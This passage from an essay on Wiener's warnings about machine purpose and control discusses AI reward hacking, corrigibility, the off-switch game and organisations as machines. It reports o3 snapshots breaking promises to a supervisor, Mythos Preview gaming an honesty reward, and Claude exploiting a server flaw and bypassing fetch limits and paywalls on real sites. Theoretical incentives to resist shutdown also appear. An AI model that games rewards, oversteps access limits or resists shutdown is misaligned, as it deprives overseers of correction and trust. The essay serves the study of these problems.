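Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could not finish without a certain tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

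The researchers used snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. These snapshots came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the released model.

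This result is not a clear example of either failure. The grader may have scored every training task correctly, in which case the measure was not wrong. But the model learned the goal of satisfying the measure, and a model with that goal will exploit any faulty measure it encounters later.

It also complicates Wiener's diagnosis of incomplete communication, because a machine can understand what people mean without having a reason to act on it. Steven Pinker has objected to stories like the bottle factory on the grounds that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence, so a really intelligent machine would not take orders so literally. Current models do understand much of what people mean, but the late o3 snapshot often acknowledged in its written reasoning that keeping the promise conflicted with finishing the task, and broke the promise anyway.

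Developers meet both problems when they train their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also found that it could earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats, a fair example of a colourful imitation of the intended purpose. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults. That figure includes tasks that were simply broken, so it does not show how many rewarded the wrong thing.

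Researchers disagree about how much a model that learns to cheat in training will misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on real training tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. The post reports cheating without such serious misbehaviour in models trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) alone. If the first result holds widely, a wrong measure can give a model bad goals that the measure never rewarded.

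### Claude on real websites

Most of this evidence comes from tests that researchers set up to catch cheating. In October 2026 there was also evidence from real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its model Claude should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

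Anthropic said these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The workarounds resemble Russell's neglected variables. Someone who sends an assistant to fetch data usually also wants it to respect a paywall, but respecting the paywall does not help deliver the data. Anthropic withheld many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites, so outsiders cannot tell whether faulty measures in training had rewarded Claude for such workarounds or whether Claude had learned the wrong lesson from sound measures.

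## Whether people can step in before it is too late

A machine with the wrong purpose does limited harm if somebody notices and stops it. Wiener therefore warned about the purposes given to machines that people cannot "efficiently interfere" with.

### Understanding that arrives late

In his 1960 article, Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs a second and a half to see the wall and reach the brake will travel 45 metres before the car starts to slow. The car will therefore hit a wall 40 metres away, however good its brakes are.

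Stepping in works only if people can notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm becomes irreversible. This is harder when a machine is fast, which leaves them less time, or complicated, which makes it take longer to understand. Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance.

People can fail to step in on time even when the machine is slow. The owner of the bottle factory could have closed it on any day of the six months it took to ruin him, but he found out too late. Wiener thought this problem arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of a slow process was science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist can foresee only a small part of what the work will lead to.

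### Sound muscles and no sensation

Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but he cannot feel the position of his body, so he cannot stand. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a man whose spinal cord has been damaged by syphilis. He watches his legs as he walks, kicking each one out in front of him, and falls over if blindfolded.

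Wiener thought that ataxia, a loss of coordination in which the muscles still work, could be as disabling as paralysis. Similarly, an overseer who has an off switch but does not know when to use it may be as helpless as one who has no switch. Testing the switch shows only that it works, not that the overseer will know when to use it.

Railways had dealt with a simple version of this problem. A signalman cannot assume that his signals and points have moved as he intended, because snow may have bent an arm or frost may have jammed the points. Each signal therefore has an indicator in the signal box that shows its actual position. The signalman already knows what that position means, but the overseer of a learning machine has to judge where its current policy is leading without an instrument that shows it.

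Late information can also make people correct too strongly. *Cybernetics* includes the mathematics of a feedback system in which a delay limits how strong a correction can safely be. If an operator always corrects by 1.2 times the last reported error and the reports are up to date, an error of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, and dies away. If the reports are one step old, a steady error of 10 becomes −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and then about 19. With reports that old, each correction must be smaller than the reported error for the system to settle.

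### "But can we?"

In a chapter on learning machines added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener answered people who had told him "again and again" that such machines pose no new threat because their owners can always turn them off. He argued that turning a machine off helps only if people know whether the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee they will know.

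He gave two reasons. The first was that the checkers program could beat Samuel, who programmed it. If Samuel had always been able to see when a game was starting to go wrong, he would have lost less often. The second was that digital computers work too fast for people to notice signs of danger and think them through.

The checkers example shows that people can be in trouble without knowing it. A worried owner can still turn the machine off early without identifying the danger point, but he loses the work it would have done. If he stops it at every faint sign of trouble, he might lose thirty good days to avoid one bad one. That is worthwhile if the bad day would bring a nuclear war, but probably not if it would only spoil a batch of bottles. Less cautious competitors will also put him under pressure.

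In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in an automatic car on its first trial unless it had a handle for taking over when he saw a tree ahead. The handle is useful because anyone can recognise a tree. Engineers can likewise design a pump to fail harmlessly, by emptying itself instead of exploding, because they understand the danger of an explosion. Wiener thought such failsafe devices were necessary but of little value against dangers that nobody has recognised, which "do not bear a label on their face".

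### Why a governor is safe

One objection is that fast machines have run without close supervision for centuries. James Watt's governor for the steam engine has two balls on a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it. Nobody approves each correction, and autopilots also make many that no pilot checks, so speed alone cannot make a machine dangerous.

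A governor is safe because it can only open or close a valve, the right speed is known, and anyone can read the actual speed from a dial. Its rule is also fixed, so engineers can calculate before using it when it will become unstable. Wiener gave the example of steering a ship by gyrocompass. No amount of feedback will keep the ship steady if the error in its course determines how fast the rudder turns. A second feedback loop, from the rudder, makes the error determine the rudder's position instead, so the ship can hold its course.

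A limit can replace a quick reaction. Railway levers, for example, interlock so that the signalman cannot set some of the most disastrous combinations of signals and points. This is a constraint in Wiener's sense, and it works however fast the trains are going.

Engineers can limit what a learning machine does, even though it may change its rule after they have finished analysing it. A learning thermostat that can only keep a house between 15 and 25 degrees is about as safe as an ordinary one. The argument about speed is therefore strongest for machines that can do a great deal before anyone checks on them, such as those that trade shares or choose military targets.

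### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, the automated system that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC, the American financial regulator, SMARS was processing 212 small customer orders when it sent millions of orders by mistake. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

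Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

An internal system at Knight Capital sent 97 emails about the error to a group of staff before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, according to an SEC press release. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the emails were not designed as alerts, so staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but it had no link to order entry, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its limits, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

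SMARS kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. One attempted repair made matters worse by removing new software from seven servers where it had been working correctly. Wiener described a similar failure in his 1961 retelling of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which the boy breaks the broom in two and both halves go on fetching water.

SMARS did not learn, and its failure came from a botched software installation, so the case is evidence about time scales, not about learning. Speed was only part of the problem. The staff had 45 minutes, which was ample time to cut a connection, but they spent it trying to understand what was happening. An automatic limit on the firm's positions could have stopped the trading before anyone understood it.

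### The off-switch game

In his answer about turning machines off, Wiener assumes that the switch will still work when somebody reaches for it. A machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to disable the switch, since a robot told to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of machine would leave the switch alone. It begins with a 1951 radio talk in which Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

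The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for her.

A robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits, an informed human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by waiting and leaving its off switch working, even though the action is probably good.

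Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the human switches the robot off, it learns that the action would have been a mistake. A robot that is certain about the action gains nothing by waiting, and it will bypass any human who might make the wrong choice.

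The human also has to see the problem. If she catches the bad case in time with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8 − 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 4*q*. That is 4*q* more than acting at once, so waiting gains nothing if she can't see the problem. If the delay from asking her reduces the value by 1, the robot should ask only if she would catch more than a quarter of the bad cases.

She may also stop good actions by mistake. If she does so with probability *r*, waiting is worth 4 + 4*q* − 8*r*. An overseer who catches half of the bad cases but also stops more than a quarter of the good ones is worse than no overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

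In this game, an overseer with ataxia, who cannot see what the machine is doing, will use the switch badly, and the machine then has less reason to leave her the switch. Studies published in 2026 suggest that people are finding it harder to follow what the most capable AI models do.

Making the robot more uncertain gives it a stronger reason to wait, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that deference therefore depends on where the information is.

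The most important assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving a machine this aim is a difficult unsolved problem. The theorem provides no reason for a robot with some other aim to wait, and people need a switch most for such a robot.

### When each side knows something different

Even a robot with the right aim may have good reason to bypass a person who knows less than it does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed this with a user who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has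 these values:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. A user on version 1 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A user on version 2 agrees, because running it is worth +2 on average. The average result is 1. The assistant does better if it runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75.

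The user would approve of this policy because it serves her better than constant questions would. But if she sees only that the assistant sometimes acts without asking, she cannot tell whether it is helping her or pursuing some other aim.

If the assistant could tell the human everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which the best policy defers to the human less often after she learns more, or after she and the assistant gain a limited way to communicate, even though neither change can make the best achievable result worse.

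### The intelligent slave

Wiener did not think slowing machines down would remove the whole problem. He compared the learning machine to a clever slave, and called slavery self-contradictory as well as cruel, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

Part of this argument applies even to a machine that, unlike a Greek slave in Rome, has nothing to resent. An intelligent assistant is useful partly because it sometimes knows better than its owner. When the owner gives a mistaken order, the assistant has to either ignore its better judgement or disobey, so it cannot be completely obedient and also make full use of its intelligence unless its owner never makes a mistake.

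Later work supports this. *The Veto Variable* summarises a finding by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine can serve them better by acting on what it infers they want than by following their literal orders, but only if it infers their preferences well.

A completely obedient machine can also be dangerous, because its owner would get no warning before making a terrible mistake. In *God and Golem*, Wiener described the mechanical slave that power-hungry people hope for, which never talks back or reproves its owner, even with "a questioning glance".

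Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible one would wait until it could pull over safely, and one with still more initiative might take the passenger somewhere it judged would do him good. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less the passenger's order determines what happens.

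Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. But he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he treats anything less than complete safety as inadequate. His conclusion does not establish how much control people could keep over less extreme systems.

Wiener's statement is also about complete subservience, but a machine might use its own judgement about nearly everything and still let people correct it or turn it off. A surgeon, for example, may decide for herself where to cut but still stop when the anaesthetist tells her to.

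### Building a machine that accepts correction

Researchers call this narrower kind of obedience corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask for a machine that lets its programmers change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also keep itself correctable as it changes, and make sure any machines it builds are correctable too.

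They wanted designers to achieve this by removing the machine's reason to mislead its programmers. They did not think adding penalties for bad behaviour would be enough, because a machine that still had that reason would look for forms of deception the penalties did not cover.

Researchers have used the example of a shutdown button to study this problem. Suppose a machine expects to earn 10 points from its normal work, and its designers award it points for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If the award is 2 points, the machine has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If the award is 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. An award of 10 makes it indifferent, but only until the points it expects from normal work change. The designers therefore need a rule that keeps adjusting the award to match what the machine would expect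 to earn if nobody pressed the button.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in this solution. A machine that is indifferent to the button will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button. It may also rig when its own button is pressed in order to raise its expected score. In their example, the machine earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, so the rule gives the machine 10 points for shutting down. The machine therefore calculates an expected score of 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

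They left the problem "wide-open". A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward function can make a machine meet all five of their requirements across a broad class of situations. In these situations the machine can shut itself down and tamper with its own reward. The proof does not rule out a machine that meets the requirements in a particular situation, or one with a different design.

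*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that many researchers have found it hard to design agents that are both useful and easy to shut down. This difficulty is close to Wiener's contradiction, applied only to the order to shut down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed machines that have no preference about how long they run, and so no reason to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates a drawback with a simple game. The game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown, and the agent can collect both coins only in the longer game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent trained in Thornley's way chooses short and long games equally often, however many extra coins the long game offers.

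### Is shutdown really so hard?

Thorstad doubts that such sacrifices are necessary. He accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some tests, but he thinks the tests are weak evidence of what systems would do when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. He also argues that the theoretical results need further assumptions. One model, for instance, assumes that we can learn nothing from a machine's training about how it will behave in new situations, although current systems often apply what they have learned to such situations.

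His main objection is that a request to shut down can change what a machine prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine could prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once somebody asks it to. An urgent request might also convince it that carrying on would be disastrous, as in the off-switch game.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a machine that would rather keep running will resist an order to stop. But the reply works only if the machine cares about people's wishes or about the disaster they are trying to prevent. Thorstad thinks his opponents have to show that future machines will lack such concerns. Someone deciding whether to run a powerful machine might reasonably want evidence that it has them. The dog's owner can also take the thing out of its mouth by force, and people might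 not be able to force a powerful machine to stop.

People may still lose control of a machine that always stops when told to. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), argue that obedience protects people only if they are vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever they should expect the machine to do harm by continuing. They add that a machine could obey every such request and keep people vigilant, but still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A Roman who relied on his Greek slave to run his estate, for example, was free to send him away but could not manage without him. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that shutting the machine down should not cause harm.

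## Organisations and armies as machines

People can stop a machine in time only if they are free to judge what it is doing. At the end of his 1954 chapter, Wiener argued that many people lack this freedom because they are parts of a machine themselves. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings, he thought it mattered little that the parts were flesh and blood. His examples were bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations. He came to this claim through a newspaper article about a machine that would govern a country.

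### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. He reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book came out. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) notes that there was then hardly a computer in the modern sense in the world, and certainly none in France.

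Dubarle thought the new machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. He grouped them with anti-aircraft predictors, chess-playing machines and a machine that might one day run a postal bank, because they all gather information and turn it into knowledge or decisions. He thought a state could also use such a machine to collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out how events were likely to develop. The machine could only deal in probabilities, but Dubarle took the anti-aircraft predictor as proof that this was enough, though Wiener's own predictor never went into service.

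Wiener quoted the review at length in English, and in his version the machine takes account of quantities that somebody can measure. The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), more naturally refers to the measures a government could take at a given moment, and Triclot reads it that way. A machine that considers only measurable quantities forecasts, while one that considers possible government measures can compare policies and recommend one.

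Dubarle borrowed the rest of the idea from game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed for situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. The state would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate all the others. It could then, without using force, give everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan. For example, a grain merchant might hold back his stock in the hope of a better price. The state, knowing the size of every harvest, could release its own grain the week before he means to sell. After a few such losses, he would sell when the plan requires.

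### Why the forecasts would fail

Dubarle did not expect this machine soon. The rules of chess stay the same during a game, but in human affairs they change as people react to the results. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just forecast that Harry Truman would lose the American presidential election.

Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose each morning between a main road and a back road, and that 700 take the main road if they hear no traffic forecast. When the government broadcasts a forecast, one driver switches to the back road for every car above 500 predicted on the main road. A forecast of 700 therefore sends 200 drivers to the back road and leaves only 500 on the main road.

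As far as Dubarle could judge, such forecasts would be stable under only two conditions. The first is that most people are unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, and those players may also arrange to keep them unaware. The second is that people are willing to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. In the example, drivers behave as the forecast predicts if they never hear it, and the government can make any forecast come true if drivers go wherever it sends them.

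He called this a hard lesson of mathematics, but he gave no proof, and there is a third possibility. A government that knows how drivers react can announce 600, so that a hundred of them switch and 600 turn up. The American social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster who knows how voters will respond to a forecast can, in principle, publish one that comes true. This works only while the response stays the same. If drivers begin to switch twice as readily, only 500 turn up after a forecast of 600. So Dubarle's two conditions are not the only ones that could work for a while, but he was right to worry about players who keep changing.

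He thought the century could lead either to endless turbulence or to a "prodigious Leviathan", a world state beside which the all-powerful state imagined by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes was a pleasant joke. In such a state, deliberate injustice might be necessary for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He suggested that the teams creating cybernetics take on some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

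Less than two years later Dubarle was much calmer. According to Triclot, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* in 1950 that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it. Triclot also connects the governing machine with French engineering. Louis Couffignal, who was building a large calculating machine in Paris, modelled it on an office of human calculators who work on different parts of a problem at once, and treated its design as a problem of organising labour. The project failed and ended in 1952.

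### Wiener's answer

Wiener agreed with much of the review, but in 1954 he was less afraid of the governing machine itself than of the people who might use one. He also feared that political leaders might govern without the machines, using techniques as indifferent to human possibility "as if they had, in fact, been conceived mechanically".

Wiener thought people's variety protected them for the time being, because no machine could yet allow for the whole range of things they might do. In his view, a machine could dominate a society only if the differences between individuals had disappeared. He did not mention that a government whose machine predicts only uniform people can improve the machine, but can also make the people more uniform. For instance, it could refuse to consider any request that does not fit the boxes on its form.

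Wiener then claimed that a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of a technique, based on game theory, used by a "machine-like group of men" who made policy. Each side looked for its best strategy, assuming that its opponents were also playing as well as they could to win. He believed that the Russians had refined the technique by allowing for the players' psychological limits, especially fatigue.

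A small example, with invented values for one of the two sides, gives an idea of what such a technique can leave out.

| | They disarm | They arm |
|---|---|---|
| We disarm | 10 | −20 |
| We arm | 2 | −5 |

A cautious planner compares the worst outcome of each choice. Disarming could bring −20 and arming only −5, so the planner arms. If the other side's planners have a similar table, they arm too, and both sides get −5 when both could have had 10. A planner who thought the other side was more than about 65 per cent likely to disarm would do better on average by disarming, but a planner following the cautious rule doesn't consider that probability.

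The rule makes sense in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Planners who treat an arms race as such a game have already ruled out any outcome in which both sides gain. Figures go in and a policy comes out, and nobody has the job of asking whether the real opponent is like the one in the theory. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener had called von Neumann's completely intelligent and ruthless player "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts".

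Wiener had little evidence that such a machine was in use. For the Russian side, he inferred it from their actions. On the American side, the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the Air Force, employed many of the leading game theorists. But an agency can study a technique without using it to decide policy, and presidents had other advisers.

### When a bureau is a machine

Wiener's claim about cogs and levers applies only to organisations that use people as parts, and he gave no test for recognising such organisations. His definition of a machine is broader and covers every bureau, even one whose staff argue about every case, so he cannot have been alarmed by an organisation just because it fits that definition.

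In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that an organised system transforms messages according to some principle. On that basis, a clerk can be considered part of the machine to the extent that this principle determines what he sends out, whoever he is and whatever he thinks of the result.

A pensions office might reject every claim that lacks a birth certificate. If a woman's certificate burned in a fire at the registry, a clerk who felt sorry for her and one who did not would both reject her claim, so the office could exchange them without changing the decision. If a clerk may accept a baptismal record instead, or send her case to a superior who will consider it, his judgement affects the outcome and he is less like a machine part. Most real clerks are somewhere in between.

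An office with fixed rules resembles the Monkey's Paw machine. One that revises its practice according to some measure of success is closer to the djinnee. Suppose the pensions office rewards its managers for the number of cases they close each week. Rejecting a doubtful claim takes ten minutes and investigating it takes two days, so the branches that reject more claims close more cases, and the others copy them. The office has learned to turn people away, though nobody ordered it and perhaps no clerk noticed the change.

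Using people as parts has advantages too. A clerk with discretion may accept a baptismal record from his cousin and refuse one from a stranger. The sociologist Max Weber thought bureaucracies worked well partly because officials decided without regard to persons. Fixed rules do damage in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee, and Wiener's literal machine goes wrong in the same cases. He concluded that people will not get the right answers from either kind of machine unless they ask the right questions.

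### When a part refuses

Unlike a lever in a machine, a person in an organisation can decide to stop taking part. Wiener did so in 1947, when he refused to supply his paper to a missile builder. Steve Heims writes in his introduction to Wiener's book that he openly refused further military work, and that most of his scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed and thought him eccentric at best. Wiener also avoided money from government agencies and companies that might compromise his independence, though he stayed at MIT, which was deeply involved in government research.

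Wiener did not expect his refusal to keep the paper from the company. A refusal is less likely to stop an organisation that can easily replace the person who refuses. Suppose an order has to pass through ten people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If none of them can be replaced, the order fails about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If each has one substitute, who is just as likely to refuse, it fails only about 2.5 per cent of the time. An organisation that wants its orders carried out therefore has a reason to make its members interchangeable, whether or not the orders are good.

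These figures assume that each person decides independently, but one open refusal may encourage others and may also make the person who gave the order reconsider. Wiener published his letter in a national magazine, so it could have both effects. An open refusal gives those in charge feedback, which London never received before the defeat at Saratoga. Somebody who quietly resigns also stops being a part of the machine, but may leave those in charge unaware that anything is wrong.

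### Wiener's doubts about a science of society

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener rejected the idea that, if organisations are machines, engineers could learn to regulate a whole society as they regulate a gun. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. He declined because he did not share their hope that the work would do much to cure society's ills.

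One of his reasons was that social statistics cover periods that are too short. Figures on the steel industry from before the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, are a poor guide to the industry afterwards. If business cycles last eight years on average, give or take two, an economist with 24 years of constant conditions can observe three cycles and estimate their average length to within about 1.2 years. Estimating it to within 0.2 years would take a hundred cycles, or eight centuries without any important change.

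The other reason was that investigators disturb what they investigate. A study of the stock market is likely to upset the market, whereas an astronomer does not move the stars by looking at them.

Wiener also thought large societies were bad at regulating themselves, and he called the state "stupider than most of its components". The theory of games suggested to him that traders would form alliances and betray them, with no lasting balance, though many Americans believed that free competition kept the economy stable. Small communities do better because public opinion eventually forces out people who keep cheating their neighbours. In a large society the rich can protect themselves from public opinion, and they own much of the press and radio through which it forms.

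This remark rests on Wiener's account of what it takes for a group to know something. In his view, a group has a piece of information only if it changes one member's behaviour in a way that other members notice and act on. By this standard, Knight Capital did not know about its trading error before the market opened, even though its staff had received 97 emails about it.

These doubts are consistent with the claim about bureaus, since someone can see that a pensions office follows a rule without being able to predict next year's prices. The doubts do count against Dubarle's machine, which would need long, steady runs of statistics. But a government may act on worthless forecasts, and a bureau whose members only carry out instructions would have trouble discovering that the forecasts are worthless.

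### What a system does

An organisation's stated purpose is often a poor guide to what it will do. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to companies and governments, proposed that "the purpose of a system is what it does", a phrase he had used since 1979. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called this a better starting point than good intentions. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car would develop another fault before the first part arrived. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer it was running a system for not supplying parts. He accepted that the purpose attributed to a system depends on the observer.

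Like the 1943 paper on purpose, the dictum identifies a system's purpose by its behaviour. Taken literally, it is too broad, because it counts every side effect as a purpose. By that standard, infecting patients would be a purpose of hospitals, since some patients catch infections there.

Feedback suggests a better way to identify an organisation's purpose, which is to look at what it corrects. If infections rise and a hospital closes wards and retrains staff until they fall, it is regulating infections. If infections double and nothing happens, while a small overspend brings in an inspector within a week, the hospital is regulating its budget, whatever purpose its charter states. This fits Beer's remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it "constantly fails to do".

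The dictum could also serve as an excuse, since a system can have a purpose that nobody in it has. Beer (1996) resisted that excuse in *The Culpabliss Error*. He coined "culpabliss" for blameworthy ignorance of consequences that people could have predicted. He complained that institutions now made decisions in committee, so nobody seemed to be at fault. In the case of a fatal mine explosion in Canada, for example, managers did not know that a report had declared the mine unsafe. Safety inspectors had confirmed the danger but did not think it was their job to check whether anyone acted on it. Beer wanted newspapers to run a weekly column called "They should have known" about such cases.

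### The gadget worshiper

Beer's managers might have preferred to know about the danger in time, but Wiener was also interested in people who would rather not be responsible. *God and Golem* describes the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they are free of human limits on speed and accuracy. Such people may also want power and be impatient with human unreliability. Wiener thought you could recognise them by their subordinates, who are meek and hard-working but useless without someone to direct them. Such a master is delighted to learn that a machine can take over his subordinates' work.

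The gadget worshiper may also want to shift the blame for a dangerous decision. Wiener wrote that people place it on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot challenge, or on a machine they presume to be objective but do not fully understand. He compared this with shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat first, and with the defence of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and pleaded that he was obeying orders. He expected the official who starts the next nuclear war to soothe his conscience in the same way.

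Another of his examples was the firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks. If one rifle in five holds a blank, each man can tell himself there is a 20 per cent chance he killed nobody. The blank makes it easier for the men to fire, but it does not give the prisoner any chance of surviving.

The gadget worshiper wants a machine that obeys him and that he can blame, but these wishes are hard to reconcile. If the machine does exactly what he orders, he has nobody else to blame. He can blame it more plausibly if it reaches its own conclusions, but then it is less obedient. To enjoy both advantages, he has to treat the machine as a tool when he uses it and as an independent expert when things go wrong.

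Wiener admitted that the desire to avoid responsibility is hard to establish in any particular case. Relying on a machine does not prove it. A doctor might use a formula because it has predicted heart attacks better than she has. She acts responsibly if she has checked its record and looks out for patients it does not suit, but she evades responsibility if she offers the formula as a reason nobody may question her.

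In 1980, Dubarle's old newspaper returned to the subject with Lucien Kalfon's article "Des machines à gouverner?", which Pièces et main d’œuvre also reprint. Kalfon reported that the average French person already appeared in two hundred files. He thought governing machines made their owners more efficient but no wiser, and that people who hid behind a machine's lack of responsibility were giving up their freedom.

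### Weizenbaum's programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had developed this point in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was known for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. In the book he quoted Wiener's warning that criticism of a machine may come too late to matter, and wrote that this had long since become reality.

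Weizenbaum's explanation relied less on speed or learning than Wiener's did. Many programmers work on a large system over many years, patching one another's work, and then move on. Eventually nobody knows all the rules the system uses to make decisions, and nobody dares to change much in case it stops working. Weizenbaum wrote that such systems have, in effect, no authors, so there is nobody to ask whether their decisions are right.

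Weizenbaum added an important point to Wiener's argument. Wiener advised that if a machine does not learn, people should first examine the laws of its action. Weizenbaum's systems did not learn, but people could no longer examine them this way. An old government department may have the same trouble with its regulations, though its clerks can notice when a rule produces an absurd result.

Weizenbaum's most troubling examples came from the Vietnam War. He wrote that officers used computers they did not understand to choose which hamlets to bomb and where troops could fire freely. During the secret bombing of Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of air strikes into false ones, which senior officials then believed. The second example does not really support his claim about missing authors, because somebody had arranged the deception. But Weizenbaum called the belief that technology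 develops inevitably "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", and insisted that people were making the choices and were responsible for them.

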